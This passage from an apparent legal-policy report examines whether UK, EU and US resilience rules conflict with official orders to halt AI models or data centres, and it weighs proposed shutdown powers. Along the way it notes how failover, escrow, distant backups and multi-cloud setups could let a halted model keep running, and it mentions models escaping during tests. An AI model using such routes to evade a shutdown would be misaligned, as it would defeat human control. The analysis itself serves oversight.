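Guidance 15A.2.10G is the most helpful passage for a halted firm. Under it, a firm should generally not try to stay within its impact tolerance if doing so would breach another regulatory obligation or conflict with the proper exercise of a discretion under the rules. The same applies if restoring the service would increase the risk of harm to its clients, financial stability or the orderly running of markets. The PRA agrees that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot trust its data. It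 adds that firms "should not be forced into inappropriate actions because of their impact tolerances".

How much this protects our bank depends on who receives the order. If a minister orders the bank itself to stop using the fraud model, restarting it would break the order. The phrase "regulatory obligation" most naturally means a duty under financial rules, and the guidance does not mention ministers. But it would be odd for the FCA to read the phrase as excluding a binding order made under an act of Parliament, because the bank would then have to choose which law to break.

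The position is weaker if the order binds only the cloud company, because the bank then has no obligation of its own to stop and might lawfully start the same model at another supplier. Under the guidance, the bank should hold back if a restart would endanger its clients or the financial system, but danger to anyone else isn't included. If the model were attacking hospital networks but not payment systems, 15A.2.10G would give the bank no clear reason to keep it off. The PRA's phrase "inappropriate actions" is broader, and its Fundamental Rules require firms to act prudently and control their affairs responsibly. A supervisor would surely sympathise with a bank that kept the model off, but the text doesn't require this.

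The FCA also lets a firm resume a degraded service if doing so is more beneficial than staying offline until everything works. Our bank could restart payments with its older fraud-screening method and leave the AI model off. That would often be the best outcome for both the supervisor and the minister.

The PRA also accepts that firms cannot be expected to meet their tolerances in circumstances "beyond severe or implausible", such as a loss of essential infrastructure like power, transport or telecommunications. A site halt would not excuse a firm under that standard, because the FCA tells firms to consider scenarios in which they lose a facility or a supplier. The same is probably true of a model halt. A hardware halt at every large operator in the country would be much more like a power cut, and a bank that missed its tolerances during one would have a reasonable defence.

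What counts as a plausible scenario can change. In 2021, few boards would have planned tests for a government order to stop an AI model. After a US order took two models offline in June 2026, a bank would struggle to call such an order implausible. As halt orders become more familiar, supervisors may come to expect firms to withstand them. A duty to withstand a halt gives firms a reason to acquire more spare copies.

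UK rules are generally less of an obstacle to a halt than the EU act. Complying with a halt order may reduce a bank's penalty under the EU act, while in the UK it may mean that the bank had no duty to resume. This protection comes from guidance and a supervisory statement, which carry less legal force than a rule. But the FCA generally treats a firm that follows its guidance as having complied with the relevant rule. If the FCA thinks a firm has got it wrong, it can give the firm individual guidance. If they still disagree, the FCA can use its statutory powers to require specific steps.

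### Leaving a supplier in a hurry

The PRA published SS2/21, on outsourcing, alongside SS1/21 in March 2021. Under SS2/21, both parties to a material outsourcing contract should agree to implement and test contingency plans, and the firm's own plan should take account of its impact tolerances. The PRA also expects firms to understand how far they rely on a supplier's subcontractors. If a bank buys an AI model through a cloud company, the model's developer may well be a subcontractor, and a halt at the developer would then stop a service the bank thinks of as the cloud company's.

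For cloud services, SS2/21 offers firms a range of options: several data centres in one region, several regions, several suppliers, or a mixture of cloud and the firm's own machines. The PRA does not rank these options, and a bank should choose according to how much it depends on the service.

The firm also needs an exit plan. SS2/21 distinguishes a planned exit, such as one made to get a better price, from a stressed exit. In a stressed exit, the PRA is concerned with whether the firm's important services continue, and it has no preferred method.

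SS2/21 encourages firms to consider temporary measures, including escrow, in which an independent party holds a copy of the supplier's technology so that customers can keep using it. This is sensible for accounting software, but if an AI model were under a halt order, escrow would give customers a copy to start after the developer had switched off its own. SS2/21 does not require escrow, so an order can forbid the release of the copy without putting the bank in breach, but the official drafting the order has to know that the copy exists.

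A replacement from another developer doesn't have this problem, but it could run short of capacity if every bank that has lost the halted model turns to the same two or three alternatives at once.

### The AWS outage and the pressure to designate suppliers

A single bank can plan its own exit from a supplier but can do little about thousands of other firms depending on the same one. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had monitored that risk since 2017. By 2021 it had concluded that reliance on a few cloud and other critical providers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave the Treasury the power to designate suppliers as critical third parties, and the regulators' rules for them took effect on 1 January 2025. The rules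 apply only to designated suppliers, however, and the Treasury designated none for the first 18 months.

On 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services had a major outage in its Northern Virginia region. Two automated programs that maintained the network address of a database service interfered with each other and left the address record empty, so other software could no longer find the database. Engineers had to repair the record by hand. The database returned after about three hours, but knock-on failures lasted most of the day. City AM reported in *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks* that Lloyds and Halifax had outages in the UK.

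British customers lost banking services because of a fault in Virginia. A foreign government's order to halt computing at a site could have the same effect, and neither the British minister nor the bank's supervisor would have any say in it. Failover may also not be enough to prevent an outage, because a service can fail while its buildings and servers are intact. In Virginia, the automation meant to keep the service reachable cut off access to it.

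The House of Commons Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* on 20 January 2026. The committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI and criticised the Treasury for being slow to use its new power. It called for AI-specific stress tests and for the designation of the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

The Bank of England rejected the "wait and see" charge. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, listed the Bank's work on AI since 2022 and noted that Treasury officials were gathering evidence for the first designations. Breeden also confirmed that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if the failure of its services would put financial stability at risk. The Committee's criticism of the pace still had some merit. By January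 2026 the rules had been in force for more than a year, while a designation takes about six months and usually begins with a regulator's recommendation, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*.

### Who is on the list

The Treasury announced the first four designations of critical third parties on 10 July 2026, in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, and they took effect three days later. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added five more companies on 17 November.

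| Designated company | Announced | Main business with financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | July 2026 | Cloud computing |
| Google Cloud EMEA Limited | July 2026 | Cloud computing |
| Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | July 2026 | Cloud computing |
| Oracle Corporation UK Limited | July 2026 | Cloud computing and databases |
| BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | November 2026 | Investment management software |
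| Bloomberg L.P. | November 2026 | Market data and trading tools |
| Bottomline Technologies Limited | November 2026 | Payment software |
| Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | November 2026 | Processing of trades |
| Form3 UK Limited | November 2026 | Payment processing |

The law sets no maximum number of designated suppliers, but the government expects the list to stay short. As in the EU, no company on the list is mainly an AI developer. Designation covers only a supplier's systemic services to finance. Whether an AI model sold through a designated company's cloud counts as a systemic service depends on how much financial firms rely on it.

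Form3 runs its payment services live on several cloud companies at once. An order that stopped one of those companies might hardly affect Form3's customers, which is presumably what regulators want. An AI developer could use the same arrangement, and a halt order addressed to a single cloud company would then achieve very little.

### Duties on critical suppliers and powers over them

The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee these suppliers jointly. A supplier must identify and manage the risks to its critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers, especially during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The rules set outcomes, much as they do for banks. They came with two policy statements, PS16/24 from the PRA and PS24/16 from the FCA, according to Regulation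 Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026).

The UK regime puts a resilience duty directly on the cloud company, whereas the EU act leaves continuity mostly to contracts between banks and suppliers. If a minister orders Amazon Web Services to stop a data centre that supports British banks, the company is subject to both the order and the duty. The duty is to manage disruption, not to stay online whatever happens. The rules even require a supplier to prepare for the termination of a systemic service for any reason, which includes helping customers recover their data. A cloud company could use that preparation to respond to a halt order, if the order gives it time.

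The regulators can gather information, investigate, and make rules for critical suppliers. Under the 2023 act they can also direct a supplier in writing to do something or not to do it. This is closer to a power to halt computing than the EU Lead Overseer's power to make recommendations. A regulator could plausibly use it to make a cloud company stop offering an unsafe AI model to banks.

Regulators would find it much harder to use this power to switch off the model for everyone. Parliament granted it to protect the services that financial firms receive, and stopping a laboratory's training run would be well outside that purpose. The supplier would have good grounds to challenge the direction in court. The power also applies only to companies that the Treasury has designated, and today those include no stand-alone AI developers.

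The regulators can publicly censure a supplier that breaks the rules, and can restrict or prohibit the services it provides to financial firms, but they cannot fine it. Banning a large cloud company would cause the disruption that the regime exists to prevent, so the threat of a ban is more credible against a smaller supplier with several competitors. Even under a ban, the supplier could keep its machines running for every customer outside finance, as it could under the EU power to make banks suspend a service.

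The regime is new, and it is not yet settled who will pay for it. The regulators want views by 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of their oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

### How far British finance depends on AI suppliers

The best figures on financial firms' use of AI come from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA run every two years. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of firms used AI and that third parties supplied a third of reported uses, up from 17% in 2022. The top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, while the top three model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers named. In 2024, therefore, a halt at one large cloud company would have affected more of these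 systems than a halt at one AI developer.

The 2026 survey found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, the ones whose loss would harm firms most (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The 2024 figure of one third is not directly comparable because it covered all uses of AI.

In April 2026, the Financial Policy Committee saw no sign that firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, Breeden wrote, but it expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly". It asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. Separately, a consortium of public bodies and companies is studying the concentration of model suppliers.

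Breeden also told the Committee that the Bank was working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests of the financial sector. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had already published two severe but plausible scenarios for firms to use, both involving attackers who use new AI technologies against financial firms. A bank could pass a test of this kind without having a plan for what to do if its own AI supplier had to stop.

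## Checking the continuity duties on market infrastructure, data centres and essential services

Our bank may set its own recovery time in both the EU and the UK. But regulators have set a two-hour recovery target for most of the shared systems it uses to pay other banks. Other laws apply to the companies that own data centres and run clouds, whose machines a halt order would switch off.

### Two hours for payment and settlement systems

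When one bank pays another, the payment usually passes through a shared system that moves money between their accounts. Trades in shares and bonds pass through similar systems. Two international committees, one of central banks and one of securities regulators, set common standards for all these systems in CPSS-IOSCO's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012). The central banks' committee has since changed its name, so the pair is now called CPMI-IOSCO.

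Under Principle 17, which covers operational risk, an operator's continuity plan should use a "secondary site", and critical computer systems should be able to "resume operations within two hours following disruptive events". The plan should also allow the operator to complete settlement by the end of the day, "even in case of extreme circumstances". According to the notes to the principle, the second site should be far enough away to have a distinct risk profile.

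The word "should" marks this as a standard, which is binding only if national or EU rules make it so. The Digital Operational Resilience Act leaves out payment system operators, but a European Central Bank regulation requires the most important ones in the euro area to have the second site and meet the two-hour limit. EU depositories and central counterparties have the same limit, and the UK kept similar rules for its own when it left the EU. Operators of British payment systems have a looser duty to "have regard" to the principles, according to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience*.

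The fixed time makes sense because these systems work to a daily deadline and usually have no substitute. Suppose a payment system fails at 14:00 and closes at 18:00. If it recovers in two hours, banks have two hours left to make the day's remaining payments, but if it takes four, they have none. A solvent bank that expected €500 million at 15:00 and had promised to pay it on at 16:00 then misses its own obligation, and the bank it owes may miss one too. A customer whose bank is down may have an account elsewhere, but a bank often has no second system for sending large payments.

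Not all operators meet the two-hour recovery standard. CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of PFMI* (2021) examined 38 volunteer operators in 29 jurisdictions. All had a second site, but a few aimed to recover in three or four hours. The distance between sites ranged from 300 metres to more than 500 kilometres, and for most operators it was 25 kilometres or less. At least one explained that a short distance lets staff travel between the sites within two hours. The time limit can therefore lead operators to keep their sites close together, even though surviving a regional disaster requires them to be farther apart. The principles set no minimum distance.

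An order that stops every data centre in one area could stop national payments, because two sites 25 kilometres apart could be in the same city, on the same electricity network or in the same cloud region.

### When two hours is too fast

A two-hour target suits fires and power cuts better than cyber-attacks, because a system restored quickly may still contain whatever brought it down. CPMI-IOSCO kept the target in its 2016 guidance on cyber resilience. Industry sources objected that quick resumption after an extreme attack could be dangerous, according to Central Banking's *Experts question CPMI-Iosco cyber guidance*. The guidance already partly addressed this by telling operators to "exercise judgement in effecting resumption" so that risks do not escalate, as quoted by the Association of Corporate Treasurers. The chapter *Operational risks* in the UK's retained rules for depositories has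 a similar exception, requiring backup systems to start without undue delay unless this would jeopardise the integrity of the securities or the confidentiality of the data.

CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), published in September, goes further and advises operators to write plans for cases in which they cannot resume within two hours. Its conditions for a safe restart include completely eradicating the root cause. It also sets out how an operator might disconnect a compromised supplier or bank, and what evidence to require before reconnecting it. Its example triggers for disconnection are cyber threats, technical failures, and financial or compliance problems.

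If a dangerous AI model got into a clearing house's systems, an operator following this advice would keep those systems off for longer than the two hours. A halt order against a supplier would also fit reasonably well under "compliance". But the toolkit is voluntary and warns against using it to measure legal compliance. An operator could cite it to show that its decision was sensible, but not to excuse breaching a binding rule.

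### The US rule for exchanges and clearing houses

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI) in 2014. It covers stock exchanges, clearing agencies, some alternative trading systems and the firms that consolidate market data.

The rule on the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, requires these firms to have backup and recovery capabilities that are "sufficiently resilient and geographically diverse". It doesn't define "geographically diverse" in miles. The firms' plans must be "reasonably designed" to resume trading by the next business day after a wide-scale disruption and critical systems within two hours. As under the EU act, a missed deadline does not by itself prove a breach.

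Deloitte's *Regulation SCI* defines critical systems as those that support functions such as clearing, settlement and the opening and closing of trading, together with any other system for which alternatives are "significantly limited or nonexistent" and whose loss would materially affect the market. This helps explain why critical systems must recover within two hours while others have a day. A trader can often buy the same share on another exchange, so a single exchange's ordinary trading can wait until the next morning.

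The critical list also includes systems that support trading halts. A regulator or an exchange may need to stop trading in an emergency, and the SEC requires plans to restore these systems as quickly as those that settle trades. An official who orders a site halt should check whether the building houses such a system, because switching it off could remove the market's own means of stopping trading in an orderly way.

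The definition includes systems that others operate for an exchange, so an exchange that moves its clearing to a cloud provider will require that provider to support a backup at a distant site.

### What NIS2 requires of clouds, data centres and telecoms

The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in December 2022, sets cybersecurity duties for medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, telecoms, cloud computing and data centres. Banks follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act instead where the two overlap. A directive takes effect through national laws, so the text that binds a particular company is usually national. Many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for passing these laws.

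Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risk and limit the impact of incidents. The listed measures include "business continuity, such as backup management and disaster recovery, and crisis management". The directive does not require a second site or set a recovery time. Telecoms and energy operators have to follow that general wording and whatever their own country has added.

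Cloud companies and data centre operators have more detailed rules to follow, because the European Commission issued an implementing regulation for them and some other digital suppliers in October 2024. They need a continuity plan with recovery objectives and conditions for activating and deactivating it. They also need at least partial redundancy of systems, facilities and staff, with the amount depending on their own risk assessment. A data centre might satisfy this with a spare cooling unit and a second power line in the same building. Where appropriate, an operator must also contract for emergency supplies such as generator fuel, so a site that loses its grid connection may be legally expected to keep running.

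The regulation's one clearly geographical requirement is that companies store backup copies of data "at sufficient distance to escape any damage from a disaster at the main site". It does not require a second set of running machines, but an operator can restart an AI model from stored files. If a cloud company's backups include a customer's model, complying with the law may therefore put a copy where a halt at the main site would not affect it.

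NIS2 may not cover an AI developer's own training site, because its preamble excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. If a minister halted a training run at such a site, there would probably be no NIS2 continuity duty to consider, but a halt at a rented site would involve the landlord's duty.

Companies must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Complete unavailability of a data centre counts as significant, so its operator would probably have to report a site halt. The maximum fine for the most important operators must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the supplier in the earlier example, with a turnover of €73 billion, 2% is €1.46 billion, about four times the maximum penalty for failing to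 cooperate with its financial overseer.

### What the Critical Entities Resilience Directive adds

The EU adopted the Critical Entities Resilience Directive alongside NIS2 to deal with floods, sabotage, terrorism and other hazards outside cybersecurity. Member states had until July 2026 to identify the operators it binds. Those operators must take measures to recover from incidents, considering "business continuity measures and the identification of alternative supply chains". The directive leaves penalties to national law.

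The main duties in the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive apply to energy companies but not to banks, telecoms operators, cloud companies or data centres, which lawmakers left to NIS2 and the financial rules. So an electricity company can owe duties under both directives, while the data centre it supplies owes them only under NIS2. The CER Directive does not require a second location either.

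For electricity, that requirement is in an older and narrower law. A 2017 EU regulation on grid emergencies requires each transmission system operator, the company that runs a high-voltage grid, to have a "geographically separate" backup control room and to be able to move its functions there within three hours. As with payment systems, requiring a separate location protects a function that nobody else can take over.

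### Data centres in the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

British data centres have had no minimum legal requirements for cybersecurity or resilience, even though the government named them critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change that by making them an essential service under regulations from 2018.

The UK government's *Data centres*, a factsheet on the bill, gives the thresholds in rated IT load, the power supplied to the computing equipment in normal operation. A data centre comes into scope at 1 megawatt, or at 10 megawatts if its owner runs it solely for its own needs. If a server with eight AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, the lower threshold is about 800 chips and the higher one about 8,000. Any British site able to train a leading model would be well above both. The whole country has about 2,000 megawatts of data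 centre capacity, according to Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), in *Data centres*, while the government wants its new AI Growth Zones to support sites of more than 500 megawatts each. Sites that the intelligence agencies run, or that handle secret government data, would be exempt.

Operators would have to manage risks to the systems their service relies on and limit the impact of incidents, "with a view to ensuring the continuity of those services". The law firm Gowling WLG reads this as including redundancy and recovery planning. The bill leaves the detail to a statutory code of practice, and neither the factsheet nor the law firm mentions a compulsory second site.

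A second site can be of little help if it shares the first one's weakness. In the government's example, a heatwave in July 2022 took down two separate data centres that served one hospital trust, and most clinical computer systems at three hospitals failed. The bill would require each operator to look after its own cooling, but customers decide where to put their spare systems, so the bill would not require a hospital to keep a copy of its records in a cooler place.

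#### Ofcom's register and incident reports

Ofcom, the communications regulator, would be the only regulator for data centres. Ministers had planned to share the role between Ofcom and a government department, but MPs changed this in committee. Operators would have to register within three months of designation and report changes within seven days, according to the minister Kanishka Narayan in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026). The opposition's spokesman, Ben Spencer, said that the government has limited information about the sector. Registration would give a minister who wanted to halt a site a current list of operators to serve with an order, but the list would not show which tenants or models are in each building. The Information Commission would still regulate cloud companies, and would share its register with the intelligence agency GCHQ.

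Operators would report significant incidents, including near misses, within 24 hours and give details within 72. They would then have to identify the customers likely to have been harmed and keep them informed, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). A site halt would probably trigger these duties. If the halt had to stay secret from a tenant suspected of running a dangerous model, the notice to customers could reveal it, so the order would have to address this risk.

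#### Penalties and timing

Ofcom could direct interim security measures and impose fines, including daily fines for continuing breaches. As introduced in November 2025, the bill capped the heaviest fines for breaching these duties at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Singapore's parliament passed a comparable law on major data centres in October 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need licences, and that fines can reach S$1 million or 10% of turnover in Singapore.

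The British bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. Even after the bill passes, its data centre duties will begin only when ministers make secondary legislation. According to Pinsent Masons' *UK cabinet changes ‘could disrupt cyber security legislation’*, the government's timetable already ran into 2029 before the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the department responsible for the bill in the summer. A halt order issued in Britain now would therefore not conflict with these duties, although it could conflict with a data centre's contracts.

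The bill has also gained AI provisions in Parliament. Ministers tabled an amendment on 19 October to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The bill would also let ministers issue directions on national security grounds, which is more important for a halt.

### Where the law requires distance

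The table compares the regimes. "Distance" means that a regime explicitly requires geographically separate capacity or copies, and the last column lists any provision for stopping on an official's order.

| Regime | Who must comply | Distance | Recovery time | Penalty | Stopping on official order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks and most financial firms | No | Firm sets its own | National law | Supervisors can suspend use of a critical supplier |
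| Same act | Depositories, central counterparties | Yes | 2 hours | National law | Same |
| Same act | Trading venues | No | Within or close to 2 hours | National law | Same |
| Same act, oversight | Critical technology suppliers | No | None | Up to 1% of average daily turnover per day, for failing to cooperate | Recommendations only |
| UK operational resilience rules | Banks, insurers and some other firms | No | Firm sets its own tolerance | Fines with no fixed maximum | No, but guidance discourages restarts that breach another regulatory obligation |
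| UK critical third party rules | Designated suppliers | No | None fixed | Censure, restriction or ban; no fine | Regulators can direct a supplier to stop an activity |
| UK retained EU rules | Depositories, central counterparties | Yes | 2 hours | Bank of England fines | No |
| Principle 17 | Major payment and settlement systems | Yes | 2 hours | None of its own | No |
| US Regulation SCI | Exchanges, clearing agencies and others | Yes | 2 hours if critical; trading by next business day | SEC enforcement | No |
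| EU NIS2 | Cloud, data centre, telecoms, energy and others | Only for backup copies at some digital suppliers | None fixed | Maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important | Supervisors can order an end to breaches |
| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Energy and other critical operators | No | None | National law | Supervisors can order remedies for breaches |
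| EU grid emergency rules | Electricity transmission operators | Yes, for control rooms | 3 hours to change rooms | National law | Grid operators can cut off customers |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law) | Data centres of 1 MW or more; 10 MW if in-house | No | None | Turnover-based and daily fines | Ministers could issue national security directions |

Nearly every "yes" under "Distance" is for an institution that has no ready substitute, such as a clearing house or a grid operator. None of these rules requires a bank, cloud company or AI developer to run a second live site at a distance.

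Many firms that are not required to have a second site have one anyway. A clearing house that rents computers needs a cloud company with two well-separated sites, and once the company has built them, it can sell the same arrangement to its other customers. They pay for it because outages are expensive. The general duties add pressure, since a supervisor deciding whether a firm's measures are "appropriate" will naturally look at what similar firms do. When most banks have a second region, a bank without one will have to explain why.

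An AI developer therefore usually keeps spare capacity because of a business decision or a promise to customers. A minister can order the developer to leave that capacity switched off without contradicting any of these rules, though customers may have claims under their contracts. An order conflicts with the rules more directly if it stops both sites of a clearing house or depository, so officials planning a site halt should first check whether the site has such tenants.

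## Finding a power to order a halt in UK and EU law

An official who tells a cloud company to switch off its machines needs a law authorising the instruction, and the company should ask which one. In Britain in December 2026, the only broad power comes from a 2004 emergency statute. More precise powers are in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament has not yet passed, or in amendments that the government opposes. The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2026, but they cover the supply of a model to customers, not the machines it runs on.

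### Emergency regulations in the UK

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, before Parliament has voted on them. The act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, injuries, and disruption to health services, communications, transport or supplies of money, energy, food or water.

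A model attacking hospital networks or bank payments would meet this definition, but one quietly copying secrets from an intelligence agency might not, because the security part covers only war and terrorism. Ministers can act before any damage is done, as long as the emergency is "about to occur".

The King normally makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice. If arranging that would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them alone. The minister must be satisfied that the measures are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate the emergency, and that the need is urgent. If another law already permits the same measure, there must also be a risk that using that law would cause serious delay or not be effective enough. A new power to order a halt would therefore make emergency regulations harder to use for the same purpose.

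Emergency regulations can do almost anything that an act of Parliament can. They can prohibit specified activities, requisition or destroy property, disapply other legislation and give powers to a minister or another named person. A minister could use them to order a model halt, a hardware halt or a site halt, and could bind the developer, the cloud company, the data centre owner and the bank in a single document. The regulations have no force abroad, so a copy of the model in Ireland would keep running.

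The main safeguards are that the measures must be proportionate to the emergency and that they expire quickly. A court can also quash them if they breach human rights. If a minister makes regulations on 1 March and lays them before Parliament on 2 March, they lapse at the end of 8 March unless both Houses have approved them, and at the end of 30 March even if they have. The minister can then make new regulations, but must meet the conditions and seek Parliament's approval again.

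The penalties for disobeying a direction are light. Regulations can make it an offence, but the maximum sentence is three months in prison and a fine at the top of the magistrates' standard scale. That may deter a site manager more than a large company. A minister who expected resistance would do better to authorise officials to enter the building and cut the power.

The government did not use Part 2 even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it relied on public health law and a new act, so no court has considered how Part 2 applies to computing. A minister would also have to write technical regulations from scratch in a few hours.

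### National security directions in Part 4 of the bill

Part 4 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the Secretary of State give binding directions to "regulated persons" when this is necessary for national security and proportionate. These are the organisations the rest of the bill covers, including cloud companies, large data centres and designated critical suppliers. Our bank would not be one, because British network security law leaves banks to the financial regulators.

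When the government introduced the bill in November 2025, it gave isolating a high-risk system as an example of what a direction might require. A minister could plausibly tell a data centre to disconnect one tenant's AI system, which comes close to a model halt at that site. If the minister ordered the whole building closed, the operator could argue that a power to make systems more secure does not extend to switching them all off. The minister would reply that the test is national security, and that a compromised system is sometimes secure only when it is off. The minister probably has the stronger argument where the danger is inside the building, but a direction to close a site as a precaution would be much easier to challenge.

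Part 4 may not reach AI developers directly. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of the bill's definitions, as UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) records. She wanted to find out whether the bill covers large language models and chatbots. If it doesn't, a minister would have to stop a developer's model through the companies that host it, unless a regulator had designated the developer as a critical supplier.

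A direction to a named company could take effect quickly. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed at least eight weeks of public consultation before a direction to a whole class of regulated persons, or less in urgent cases, but his proposal exempted directions to a single company. As introduced, the bill set the maximum penalty for disobeying a direction at £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the supplier with a turnover of €73 billion, the maximum would be €7.3 billion, far more than the penalty for refusal under emergency regulations.

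Parliament would normally see each direction. In a letter of 19 February 2026, quoted in Parallel Parliament (2026), the minister told MPs that the government's "default position" was to lay copies before Parliament. If national security prevented this, the government might let MPs read a direction in a private room, or brief individual opposition spokespeople. The government would also have to publish a report every five years, which should review any use of the powers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2026). These arrangements do not give Parliament a vote on whether a direction continues.

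#### Removing a vendor's products

In August 2026 the UK government proposed amendments aimed at suppliers it considers a security risk. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that they include a potential ban on buying from these suppliers. The amendments also cover disabling or removing products already in use.

If the vendor is an AI developer and the product is its model, an instruction to disable the product would be a model halt carried out by customers. A hospital trust or an electricity company would stop using the model, but the developer could keep running it for everyone else, as a supplier can when EU supervisors make banks suspend its service.

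Britain's use of a similar power suggests that removal can be slow. In October 2022 the government used a telecoms law to order network operators to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Software is easier to disable than equipment on a mast, so a ministerial order against a model could set a deadline of hours. But an operator that has built a model into its control systems may be unable to remove it safely that fast.

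#### The October clause on AI companies

The amendment that ministers tabled on 19 October would extend beyond vendors' customers to the AI companies themselves. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected that it would cover companies anywhere in the world and give the government very broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms.

Inspection could supply evidence that a minister needs before ordering a halt, though it would not itself stop a model. Anthropic did not notice its own incidents for months, so officials without access to a developer's records have little chance of doing better. However, Telecompaper reported that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry have to follow the clause, so it will not help in an emergency soon. A developer with no staff or assets in Britain could also ignore an inspector, unless its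 own government cooperated.

### The last-resort clause

The only power proposed for the bill that was written specifically to shut down AI came from backbenchers. Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled it in the House of Commons as new clause 12, with support from 11 other MPs, including Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru MP and an independent, according to UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones tabled a revised version in the House of Lords in August. The two versions share much of their wording but differ in whom they would apply to.

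| | Sobel's version (Commons) | Clement-Jones's version (Lords) |
|---|---|---|
| What a minister could shut down | Data centres, and AI systems that a data centre makes available to many people in the UK or to essential services | Data centres, and AI systems available to many people in the UK or to essential services |
| AI that can trigger the power | Only widely available systems of that kind | Those systems, and any other AI system operating from data centres |
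| Who must prepare | Data centre operators | Data centre operators and AI providers |
| Sentence for failing to prepare | None stated | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both |

Both versions provide that regulations "may" give the Secretary of State a shutdown power. The power would therefore not exist on the day the bill became law, and a minister who disliked the idea could choose not to make the regulations.

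#### What counts as an emergency

The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe three things: that a network or information system protected by the bill has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. "Reasonable grounds" is an objective standard that a court can check, but it does not require proof. The clause covers AI that acts on its own as well as AI that a person misuses.

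The minister can use the clause only if a compromise already exists. If a developer warned the government that its model was likely to break out the next day, the minister could not use the clause yet. The government could make emergency regulations, because they cover emergencies that are about to occur.

Sobel's wording also leaves out unreleased models, because the AI system behind the compromise must be one that a data centre makes available to many people or to essential services. A model that escaped during a test before its release would not qualify, although escapes during tests are the best evidence so far that AI models can get into outside systems. Clement-Jones's version fixes this by including any AI system "operating from data centres", but its power to shut down an AI system without closing the data centre extends only to widely available systems. To stop an unreleased model,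 a minister would have to close the whole data centre. If the model used 5 megawatts at a 50-megawatt site, 90% of the electricity cut off would have served other work.

A catastrophic risk is one with a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to severe, large-scale harm to human life; significant degradation of the country's security, defence or intelligence capabilities; or large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services. The third outcome is a low bar for "catastrophic", because a serious cloud outage could meet it if an error by an AI system managing the network caused the outage.

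A shutdown could cause large-scale disruption to essential services. If a hospital trust keeps its records in the data centre that a minister closes, the closure may harm patients sooner than the AI would. The clause doesn't require the minister to compare the two harms, or to try halting the model before halting the whole site. General public law and human rights law would still require some balancing. But Part 4 and emergency regulations both have an express proportionality test, and this clause should have one too, because it is the power most likely to cut off a hospital.

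#### Equipment, drills and restarting

The regulations would have to require operators, in advance, to have the equipment to carry out a shutdown, maintain a secure channel through which the Secretary of State can reach them, hold regular emergency exercises, and complete a set process before they restart. The secure channel is probably the cheapest requirement and among the most useful, since an operator that receives a shutdown order by email has good reason to suspect fraud.

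Before restarting, an operator would have to report the incident and take measures to prevent a recurrence. The clause does not specify who decides whether those measures are good enough, and it makes no separate arrangement for other tenants. Our British bank, with its six-hour tolerance, might have to wait for an investigation into someone else's model before its servers in that building could restart.

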